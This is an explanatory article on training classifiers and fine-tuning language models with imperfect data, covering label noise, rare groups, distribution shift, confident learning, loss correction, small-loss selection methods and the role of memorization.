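# Using knowledge of the training data distribution to train models on imperfect data

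## Faults in training data and why they are hard to tell apart

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples with recorded answers. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as "horse". A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for x lies from y, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

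$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

Developers care about the loss on the data that a model will be used on later. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats the average loss on the training data as a practical substitute for the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute. This substitute works well if the recorded labels are correct and the training distribution (the probabilities of each kind of input and label in the training data) matches the deployment distribution (the same probabilities in the data the model is used on). Large datasets seldom meet both conditions. Developers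 can often measure how a dataset falls short, such as how many labels are wrong and in which classes, or which kinds of example are scarce. These measurements can help them choose a training method, provided they have identified the right fault.

### Wrong labels and degraded inputs

Label noise means that recorded labels differ from the true ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes its three standard forms. In uniform noise, every wrong label is equally likely whatever the true label is, as when a clerk entering product codes occasionally hits a random key. In class-dependent noise, the chance of each error depends on the true class. For example, volunteers sorting pictures confuse cats with dogs far more often than with lorries. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the particular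 input, so a volunteer who labels a dog correctly in a daylight photograph may label the same dog "cat" in a dim one.

A noise transition matrix records the first two forms. It is a table that gives, for each true class, the probability of each recorded label. With invented figures for the volunteers:

| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
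| Dog | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Lorry | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Each row of the matrix sums to one. Uniform noise at rate δ over K classes puts 1 − δ on the diagonal and δ/(K − 1) everywhere else, so ten classes with 20% noise give 0.8 on the diagonal and about 0.022 elsewhere. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) and some other works transpose the matrix, so that columns stand for true classes. The matrix is useful because it relates the recorded labels, which a developer can observe, to the true classes, which she wants to predict. For any input, multiplying the true-class probabilities by the matrix gives the probabilities of the recorded labels. Correction methods use this relationship to recover the best classifier for the true labels from noisy ones.

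The scheme fails when noise depends on the input. In the synthetic version that *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes, every example has its own vector of transition probabilities, so two images of dogs can have different chances of being labeled "cat". A dataset with one label per image has only one observation for each unknown vector, which is too few to estimate the vectors without further assumptions. People often assume class-dependent noise anyway, and de Juan and colleagues note that this assumption has worked even when the noise varies between inputs.

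Degraded inputs are a separate fault from wrong labels, though they often cause them. As a traffic camera's lens clouds over the years, its pictures get worse, but the correct labels for them do not change. Islam and colleagues degraded images on purpose and had a pool of classifiers label them. Lowering the contrast of one dog photograph left little but a silhouette, and "cat" became the plausible label. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two well-known methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when a comparable amount of noise came from error-prone labellers. The error rate therefore does not fully describe a dataset's labels.

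### Rare groups and shifted distributions

A group is a subpopulation of the data, such as a class, a demographic group, or a combination like cows on beaches. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving system whose training images show mostly standard vehicles, although the system must also recognize emergency vehicles and animals with very high accuracy. Many rare groups together form a long tail, which makes up a sizeable share of the data. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) points out that well-known image collections don't show this long tail because their makers balanced the classes by hand, throwing away annotated images to do so.

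Average loss weights each group by its share of the examples. If a rare group makes up 0.5% of the examples, a model can get every one of them wrong and still reach 99.5% accuracy. That may be tolerable if the group is equally rare in deployment. Often it is more common there, and the problem then also involves distribution shift, a difference between the training and deployment distributions.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a work on predicting students' answers, sorts shifts by writing the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

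$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays fixed. The textbook example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x | y) stays fixed. During flu season, for example, more patients have influenza, but it causes the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, for example, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on the region.

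Rare groups fall under what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and the mixing proportions change while the distribution within each group stays the same. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call the severe version low-data drift, where a value of some attribute, such as one hospital among several, is much rarer in training than in the test data. When the value is absent from training altogether, some definitions of shift no longer apply. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) observes that the usual measures of concept shift are meaningless for inputs that occur in only the training data or only the test data, because there is nothing to compare them with.

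The categories also overlap with label noise. If annotators label a tenth of all cats as dogs, the relation between inputs and recorded labels in training differs from the true relation in deployment, which is formally a concept shift. The textbook chapter gives the extreme case, in which the labels for cats and dogs are swapped. The inputs stay the same, so inspecting them could not reveal the shift.

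### One weight, two opposite uses

A developer who knows about one of these faults can respond through data weights. A data weight is a number by which one example's loss is multiplied in training, so that training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

A weight of zero removes an example from training, and a weight of ten counts it ten times. Under covariate shift, a principled weight is the probability of the input in deployment divided by its probability in training. If cartoons make up 1% of the training images and 20% of the images in deployment, each cartoon gets a weight of 20. This method fails when the training data contains no cartoons, because the ratio is then infinite and there is no example to apply the weight to.

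When a dataset contains both rare groups and wrong labels, high loss alone doesn't show which of the two an example is. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 images belong to a rare group and are labeled correctly, while another 100 show common things but are labeled wrongly. Early in training, the model has a high loss on all 150 and a low loss on the rest. If the developer takes high loss as a sign of a wrong label and deletes the 150 images, she removes the whole rare group along with the wrong labels. If she takes it as a sign that the model has neglected a rare group and gives each of the 150 ten times the weight of the other images, the rare group's share of the total weight rises from 0.5% to 4.4%, but the share of the wrongly labeled images rises from 1% to 8.8%.

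To delete the 100 mislabeled images and give extra weight to only the 50 rare ones, she would need a list of which images are which. The rare group would then make up 4.8% of the total weight, and no wrong labels would remain.

Ren and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels prefer examples with small losses, because these are more likely to be clean, while methods for class imbalance prefer examples with large losses, because these are more likely to come from the minority class. Focal loss, a common training loss, gives more weight to examples that the model finds difficult. The two losses that *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) examines instead give less weight to examples whose recorded label has a low predicted probability. Distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set, also emphasizes examples with large losses, as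 focal loss does.

Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Metadata Archaeology* that removing suspected noise and giving more weight to high-loss examples fail for the same reason. Both methods assume that a dataset has only one kind of fault and that the developer already knows which. Removing suspected noise also discards useful rare examples, while giving more weight to high-loss examples makes performance fall quickly once even a small amount of noise is present.

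### Why the loss does not separate them

The cross-entropy of an example depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so it cannot distinguish an unusual example from a mislabelled one. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a picture of an unusual horse labelled "horse" and a picture of a horse labelled "donkey". If the model gives each recorded label a probability of 0.05, both pictures have a loss of about 3. The unusual horse has a high loss because the model was trained on too few horses like it, and training on more of them would lower the loss. Training on more horses would raise the loss of the other picture, because its label is false.

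D'souza and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, so that 20% of the examples were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and the rest were typical. Then they ranked the examples throughout training by the probability the model gave to the recorded label. In plain training, the atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew until the ranking could not distinguish them. Data augmentation, which adds flipped and cropped versions of the images, made the two groups easier to distinguish, especially when the researchers applied it only to the lowest-ranked fifth. That is encouraging, but shuffled labels are a mild test, because an implausible label such as "lorry" on a photograph of a horse is easier to catch than a plausible one such as "donkey".

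Other scores from the same model have the same problem. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predicted probabilities, and it tends to stay high for wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a harmless mole mislabeled "melanoma" with a correctly labeled mole that is hard to classify, and concludes that entropy alone cannot reliably distinguish such cases. Tracking the loss over many epochs (passes through the training data) gives more information than a single measurement, but the result still depends on which categories the method uses. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) sorts loss histories into two clusters, correct and incorrect, so a rare image must be assigned to one of them.

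Wrong labels also become harder to detect as training continues, because they have a high loss only until the model fits them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got 40% of the labels wrong. It used the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell from about 0.98 after two epochs to about 0.75 after forty. However, an early check tends to flag difficult examples as well as wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which the experiment counts as clean, one model's predictions disagreed with 8.8% of the labels after two epochs because it had not learned those images yet. After forty epochs the disagreement was zero, both there and on a version with 41% wrong labels,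 so checking for disagreement that late would miss the wrong labels.

### What can separate them

Telling faults in training data apart requires information beyond a single loss value. This information can come from group labels, a target set, repeated training runs, a reference model or assumptions about the noise. The cases in the following sections differ in which of these they use.

What a given loss implies about a label depends on the assumed noise. Suppose that a picture labeled "donkey" is, by the best available estimate, 95% likely to show a horse and 5% likely to show a donkey. If annotators swap the two animals 2% of the time, the chance that the label is wrong is 0.95 × 0.02 divided by (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 28%. If they swap them 20% of the time, it is 83%. The same picture is therefore probably a rare donkey in the first case and probably a labeling error in the second.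 This calculation relies on the 95% estimate, which comes from a model and is least reliable for rare inputs. Estimates of the swap rate have a similar weakness. The common approach looks for anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain, and uses their recorded labels to estimate the transition probabilities. De Juan and colleagues warn that a poor probability estimate at one anchor point can make the whole estimate inaccurate.

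With group labels, such as a record of which hospital each scan came from, a developer can give more weight to scans from a rare hospital without looking at the loss. Wiles and colleagues give the weight as desired frequency divided by training frequency, which requires the attributes to be known. This weighting doesn't correct wrong labels within a group. When the group is itself a class, it also weights up examples wrongly given that class's label. If 10 of the 100 mislabelled images carry the label of a rare class with 50 true members, a sixth of the images the developer weights up are mislabelled.

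A target set is a small trusted dataset that represents the intended use. Ren and colleagues call the problem "inherently ill-defined" without a proper definition of an unbiased test set, and their method uses a trusted set to help distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones. At each training step, it compares the parameter change that would lower the loss on a training example with the change that would lower the loss on the trusted set. The example gets a positive weight if the two changes point in similar directions and zero if they point in opposite directions. An unusual horse can therefore get a positive weight, while a horse labeled "donkey" should not. The method takes roughly three times as much computation as ordinary training. It also needs unusual horses in the trusted set. If the set holds only common ones, the method has little basis for giving weight to the 50 rare images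 in the example above.

Training models repeatedly on different samples of the data shows how the prediction for an example depends on which other examples were present. It also shows whether the example is memorized, meaning that the model gets its recorded label right only when the example is in the training set. Siddiqui and colleagues use such runs indirectly, by choosing known atypical images with a published score that estimates from them how well models predict an image they were not trained on. They add images with random labels and a few other kinds, 250 of each, and train on all of them together with the rest of the data. They then give each remaining example the most common category among the 20 known examples with the most similar loss histories. This method has separate categories for rare and wrong examples, which the two-cluster method does not.

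A reference model is a second model, usually trained on cleaner or better-matched data, whose loss is subtracted from the first model's loss to give the excess loss. If the first model has a loss of 3 on the unusual horse and the reference model has a loss of 0.4, the excess is 2.6, and the first model can still learn from that example. On the horse labelled "donkey", the reference model's loss will also be about 3, so the excess is close to zero. This works only if the reference model learned from enough unusual horses. Otherwise its loss on them is also about 3, and selecting examples by excess loss removes the rare group along with the errors.

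## Estimating label errors in image datasets

Much research on image classification relies on a few public datasets, such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers knew that ImageNet's training labels contained errors, but they usually treated the labels in test sets as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio.

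Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, since one of the collections holds 50 million drawings. The audit therefore used a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) to choose which examples people should check.

### Confident learning step by step

Confident learning needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. The predictions must be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier did not train on the example it is predicting. Otherwise it could have memorized a wrong label and would give that label a high probability. Such predictions usually come from splitting the data into four parts, training on three, predicting the fourth, and repeating until every example has a prediction.

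Each class then gets its own threshold. This is the average probability that the classifier gives to class j over the set X_j of examples with the recorded label j:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. The method counts an image labeled "dog" with a probability of 0.35 for dog and 0.65 for fox as a likely fox, because 0.65 exceeds the fox threshold. An image labeled "fox" with 0.3 for fox and 0.7 for dog reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, even though the classifier rates "dog" as more probable. If an image reaches several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes.

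These thresholds protect rare classes, which often get lower probabilities from a classifier and so have lower thresholds. They give less protection to unusual members of a common class, because each threshold reflects the average member of its class.

The next step is a table of counts of recorded labels against likely true classes. With invented figures for 1,000 images labeled "dog" and 200 labeled "fox":

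| Recorded label | Likely dog | Likely fox | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Fox | 15 | 135 | 50 |

Scaling each row up to its full number of images gives 900 dogs and 100 foxes among the images labeled "dog", and 20 dogs and 180 foxes among those labeled "fox". About 120 of the 1,200 labels (10%) are therefore wrong. The columns also give an estimate of the noise transition matrix: an estimated 36% of foxes (100 of 280) are labeled "dog", while only 2% of dogs are labeled "fox".

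In the last step, pruning, a developer can remove the 95 likely errors in the table. Or she can use the scaled figures and remove the 100 "dog" images and 20 "fox" images with the lowest probability for their recorded label. The method then gives the remaining foxes a data weight of 280/180, or about 1.56, to make up for the mislabeled foxes she removed.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that this procedure can find the label errors exactly under some conditions. The noise must depend only on the true class, and each label must be more likely for true members of its class than for members of any other class. The classifier's probabilities may be wrong, but not by enough to cross a threshold in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10 with 20% artificial errors, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the images it flagged were labeled correctly. Training on the cleaned data still raised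 test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% errors, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, and with 70% errors only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

### What people found when they checked the labels

For the audit, Northcutt and colleagues showed flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five workers looked at each example and chose between the recorded label, the label that the classifier suggested, both, or neither. If fewer than three of them chose the recorded label, the example counted as an error. The results for the image datasets were:

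| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% (estimate) |

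The text and audio datasets had error rates between 1.1% and 3.9%.

Deleting every flagged image from CIFAR-10 would have removed four correct labels for each wrong one, whereas three quarters of the flagged QuickDraw sketches that workers checked were mislabeled. Part of the reason is that when wrong labels are scarce, most of the examples a classifier flags are correctly labeled but unusual. The error rate doesn't fully explain the difference, because CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have almost the same rate, yet workers confirmed errors in 26% of the flagged images in CIFAR-100 and 54% in ImageNet.

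One false alarm was a picture correctly labeled "airplane" that showed the runway from the pilot's seat, and few pictures of airplanes look like that. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the label errors that confident learning flagged and those that people recognized.

Confident learning also missed many errors. In a second check, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the Mechanical Turk workers' five. They judged 16% of the unflagged images to be errors. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, this raises the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. The higher figure depends on what counts as an error. By the experts' figures, roughly half of the images counted as errors show the recorded class along with another, so their labels are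 incomplete rather than false.

Wrong test labels can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. On the ImageNet images where workers agreed on a different label, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce the annotators' systematic errors. But some of the change may come from how they selected the images. Every corrected label was a ResNet-50's prediction that workers then confirmed, which favors networks similar to ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. Over the whole validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

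### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the noise transition matrix does not have to remove anything. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, keep every example and change the loss. Their forward correction turns the model's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the recorded label, and compares that with the label in the dataset. If T_ji is the probability that a member of class j gets the label i, the loss for an example with recorded label i is

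$$-\log\sum_{j}T_{ji}\,\hat p(y=j\mid x)$$

Take two classes with

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

so that annotators mislabel 10% of the first class and 30% of the second. Suppose that the model gives an image a probability of 0.8 for the first class and 0.2 for the second. The probability that the recorded label is the first class is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the probability that it is the second is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. Training compares (0.78, 0.22) with the recorded label, instead of (0.8, 0.2).

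The correction matters more when the model is confident. If it gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the recorded label is the second class, the ordinary loss is 4.6. The corrected prediction for that label is 0.106, so the corrected loss is 2.2. Ordinary training would teach the model to give clear members of the first class a probability of 0.9, because a tenth of them have the other label. With the correction, the model can give them a probability of 1 and still match the recorded labels. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the right T, the classifier that minimizes the expected corrected loss on noisy labels also minimizes the ordinary loss on clean labels. They tested a backward correction too, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, but the forward correction did better.

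In most applications T is unknown, and estimating it requires further assumptions. Each class must have some anchor points, which are examples that unmistakably belong to it. The dataset must be large enough, and the network flexible enough, for the network to learn the probabilities of the recorded labels accurately. The proof also requires that T have an inverse and that the noise depend only on the class. If the network then gives an anchor point of the second class probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, these are the second row of T. Patrini and colleagues say the estimate of T was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness in their experiments.

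### Training on examples with small losses

With 100 classes, T has 10,000 entries. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) avoids estimating T by training only on the examples with the smallest losses in each batch. This works because networks fit common patterns before they fit wrong labels. Thousands of correctly labeled horses share visible features, so training on one of them also lowers the loss on the others. The network takes longer to fit scattered wrong labels because they share no such features and it has to memorize them one by one. This fits Li, Fan and colleagues' finding that wrong labels become harder to detect by their loss as training continues.

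Co-teaching starts by training on all the examples, because an untrained network's losses don't show which labels are wrong. Over the first ten epochs, it lowers the share of each batch it keeps to one minus the noise rate, so with 45% noise and batches of 128, it ends up training on about 70 examples from each. The developer therefore needs to know the overall noise rate or estimate it from a validation set.

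Co-teaching trains two networks with different starting parameters, and each selects the examples that the other trains on. A single network that chose its own examples would reinforce its own mistakes, but with two networks, a wrong label that one has started to fit may still have a high loss in the other.

Han and colleagues tested a hard case on MNIST, where 45% of the images of each digit were labeled as one particular other digit. Ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 87.6%. Forward correction with an estimated T reached 0.24%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the estimate had mixed up the classes. When 20% of the labels were wrong at random, forward correction did slightly better than Co-teaching, with 98.8% against 97.3%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uneven noise, Northcutt and colleagues measured 58.1% for Co-teaching, only slightly above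 the 57.3% for ordinary training and well below the 86.9% for confident learning. Confident learning is their own method, but they ran the official code for Co-teaching.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses a model's loss on each example to estimate how likely the example's label is to be correct. It fits two bell curves to the losses of all examples, one for clean labels and one for noisy ones (*SemiNLL*, 2020). Suppose the clean curve accounts for 80% of the examples and has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the noisy curve accounts for the rest and has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An example with a loss of 0.9 then has a 94% chance of being clean, and one with a loss of 1.5 has about a 1% chance.

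DivideMix discards the suspect labels but keeps the images. Again, each of two networks divides the data for the other. The networks then train on these images with semi-supervised learning, in which their predictions replace the missing labels. *SemiNLL* points out that DivideMix divides the data only once per epoch, so a wrong division affects training for the whole epoch, and proposes dividing each batch separately.

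Selecting by loss can also remove rare examples with correct labels. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) found that even with methods such as DivideMix, label errors made predicted probabilities less reliable for a minority group at noise rates that barely affected the majority group.

### Human errors and artificial noise

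Most of these experiments used artificial errors, so the researchers knew the true labels and could set the noise rate. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N offer a more realistic test because they pair the photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with new labels from human annotators. With one annotator per image, 17% of the labels are wrong in CIFAR-10N and 40% in CIFAR-100N.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on both kinds of error. One was confident learning with a fully trained network. Another, called SEMD, applies confident learning to a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a network already trained on images and their captions. A third used CLIP alone, without training it on the noisy labels, and flagged every image whose label differed from CLIP's best match. The table gives F1 scores,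 which combine the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. For the artificial errors, the study relabeled 30% of the images in each class as one other class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, artificial | CIFAR-10N, human | CIFAR-100, artificial | CIFAR-100N, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 0.964 | 0.881 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| SEMD | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.851 | 0.739 |
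| CLIP alone | 0.876 | 0.770 | 0.686 | 0.779 |

F1 scores tend to rise with the share of wrong labels, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The human labels in CIFAR-100N contained more errors than the artificial ones, so SEMD's score should have been higher there, but it dropped. A likely reason is that people confuse classes that look alike, such as crocodiles and alligators, and classifiers do too. A classifier trained on these labels can also learn the annotators' habits, which may be why CLIP alone did best on CIFAR-100N. Islam and colleagues' experiments with degraded photographs also suggest that success on random errors does not reliably predict success on errors that depend on the image.

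### Whether automated cleaning improves the trained model

Finding wrong labels is useful for training only if removing them improves the model. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues removed the training images whose labels confident learning had flagged, then trained new networks. Accuracy rose moderately, although the training set had shrunk by up to about 10%. They also had people check 500 of the flagged images, and 58% had a problem of some kind. Many of these problems came from the list of classes. For instance, the method counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as likely missiles, but a missile is a projectile. Annotators could not have avoided such conflicts, and fixing the classes would help more than deleting the images.

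Srikanth and colleagues tested cleaning on two datasets whose training labels contain real errors and whose test labels come from experts. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays, with training labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. METER-ML contains 86,599 aerial and satellite images of sites that emit methane, with training labels from public records that are sometimes out of date. An image in either dataset can have several labels. Discarding only the suspect labels worked better than discarding every image with a low overall label score, which worked badly.

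Cleaning helped mainly when training data were scarce, at around 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the percent chance that the model scores a random image with the condition or site above a random one without it. With 5% of CheXpert, cleaning raised the AUC by 3.3 points for an enlarged heart and 0.3 for lung consolidation, but lowered it by 0.5 for edema. With 5% of METER-ML, the AUC rose by 6.1 points for landfills and stayed the same for wastewater plants. On the larger subsets, the differences were small and went in both directions, and cleaning seemed to worsen the detection of consolidation.

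Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models with more data are less sensitive to wrong labels, and that the detector also removes correct and informative labels. They got their best results by trying several amounts of removal for each class and keeping whichever did best on a validation set with expert labels. A developer without such a set could not choose the amount this way, and might remove too much or too little.

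### Wrong answers in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on examples of a task, has similar data quality problems. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong answers with those of typing and grammar errors in the input. It tests GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

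To create wrong answers, the experiment flipped the label of a review, or replaced the correct answer or translation with an unrelated one. For the other two kinds of noise, it altered about 10% of the words in an input with typing errors or about 15% with grammar errors, and left the answer correct. The table shows the scores on clean test data when 40% of the training examples had a given fault:

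| Task and measure | Model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, F1 | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, BLEU | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
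| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did the most damage in every row, though the size of the loss varied widely. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model still learns something true from a review with a few typos but something false from one with a flipped label. A developer with a limited budget for checking this kind of data should still check the answers before the spelling. Flipped preferences between two answers, which are common in reward model data, are the same kind of wrong label.

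The study also reports that typing and grammar errors sometimes improved the scores, but this evidence is weak. On reviews, Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean data, and on questions it scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%. Such jumps suggest that scores varied widely by chance between training runs, and the study repeated few of its settings. Li and Sen later extended the work, under the same title, to five models and four tasks, and concluded that wrong labels "generally" cause the largest loss.

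The wrong answers in these experiments were also random, as in much of the research on images. Earlier work cited in the study found that BERT, an older language model, performed well despite artificial label errors but much worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the input.

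## Rare examples and memorization in ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Many cleaning methods treat an example as suspect when a classifier trained on the rest of the data cannot predict its label. A network can still get such an example right by memorizing it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that a learner often has to memorize single examples to reach the best possible accuracy, and that some of those examples will have wrong labels. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually teach that memorization is the opposite of learning rules that carry over to new data.

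### Why a single example can be worth memorizing

Feldman models a class like "bird" as a mixture of many kinds of image, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and most are rare. In the simplest version of the model, all images of one kind are identical and have the same correct label. The learner gets n labeled examples but not the frequency of each kind, and it often cannot infer one kind's label from the labels of the others.

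In one of Feldman's examples, half of the population consists of kinds of image that each have a frequency of 1/n, and the other half of kinds that each have a frequency of 1/n². If n is 1,000, the first half contains 500 kinds and the second contains 500,000. A training set of 1,000 images will then include about 184 kinds from the first half exactly once, and about 500 from the second. Memorizing the 184 labels makes the learner right on 18.4% of the population, while memorizing the other 500 adds only 0.05%. But when a kind has appeared only once, the learner can't tell which half it belongs to, so it has to memorize all 684 labels to be sure of getting the 184 that matter most.

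Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each example that appears once and that the trained model gets wrong:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of such examples})$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once among n examples. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

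The proof assumes that frequencies and labels are independent, so how common a kind is can be estimated only from how often it appeared in the training set. The expected error is then the sum, over all kinds, of the kind's expected frequency times the chance that the model gets it wrong. The best learner repeats the label it saw for each kind in the training set, which reduces that kind's contribution to zero, and chooses the most probable label for every other kind. A learner that gets a kind wrong after seeing it once adds τ₁ to its expected error.

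Feldman models real data with a Zipf distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and each one that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error. If there are ten equally common classes and the model only guesses on these examples, its error is about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

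When data has a long tail, the benefit of memorization comes almost entirely from kinds of example with a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Feldman proves that if every kind is either far more common or far rarer than that, ignoring the examples that appear once barely increases error, however many there are.

### When a wrong label is worth memorizing

Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels by multiplying the penalty for each error by a margin. The margin is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label, given everything else in the dataset. If annotators replace 20% of labels with random ones, and nothing else in the data indicates the label of an isolated image, the margin is 0.8. The learner then does best to memorize all such labels, including the wrong ones.

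When a mislabeled image is of a common kind, a model can learn its true label from the other images of that kind, so memorizing the recorded label is unnecessary and can do harm. This helps explain how Northcutt and colleagues could raise accuracy by deleting the images that confident learning flagged, since a flag suggests that the margin is negative. But flags can be wrong for isolated images, such as the airplane photographed from the pilot's seat.

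The theory also assumes that memorizing one photograph changes a model's predictions for others of the same kind. Otherwise memorizing it would not help, since no two photographs are identical. Feldman proves that this happens for some nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, and for linear classifiers under certain conditions. Feldman argues that it also happens for deep networks because they share some properties with both. The theory further assumes that the model cannot predict the rare labels without having seen them. A network that had already learned from many similar images elsewhere might need to memorize fewer rare labels.

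Experiments with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can change the model, indirectly support the theory. Feldman cites one in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Other work found larger losses for groups with fewer examples, as the theory predicts. But private training also adds noise to the learning process, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of memorization.

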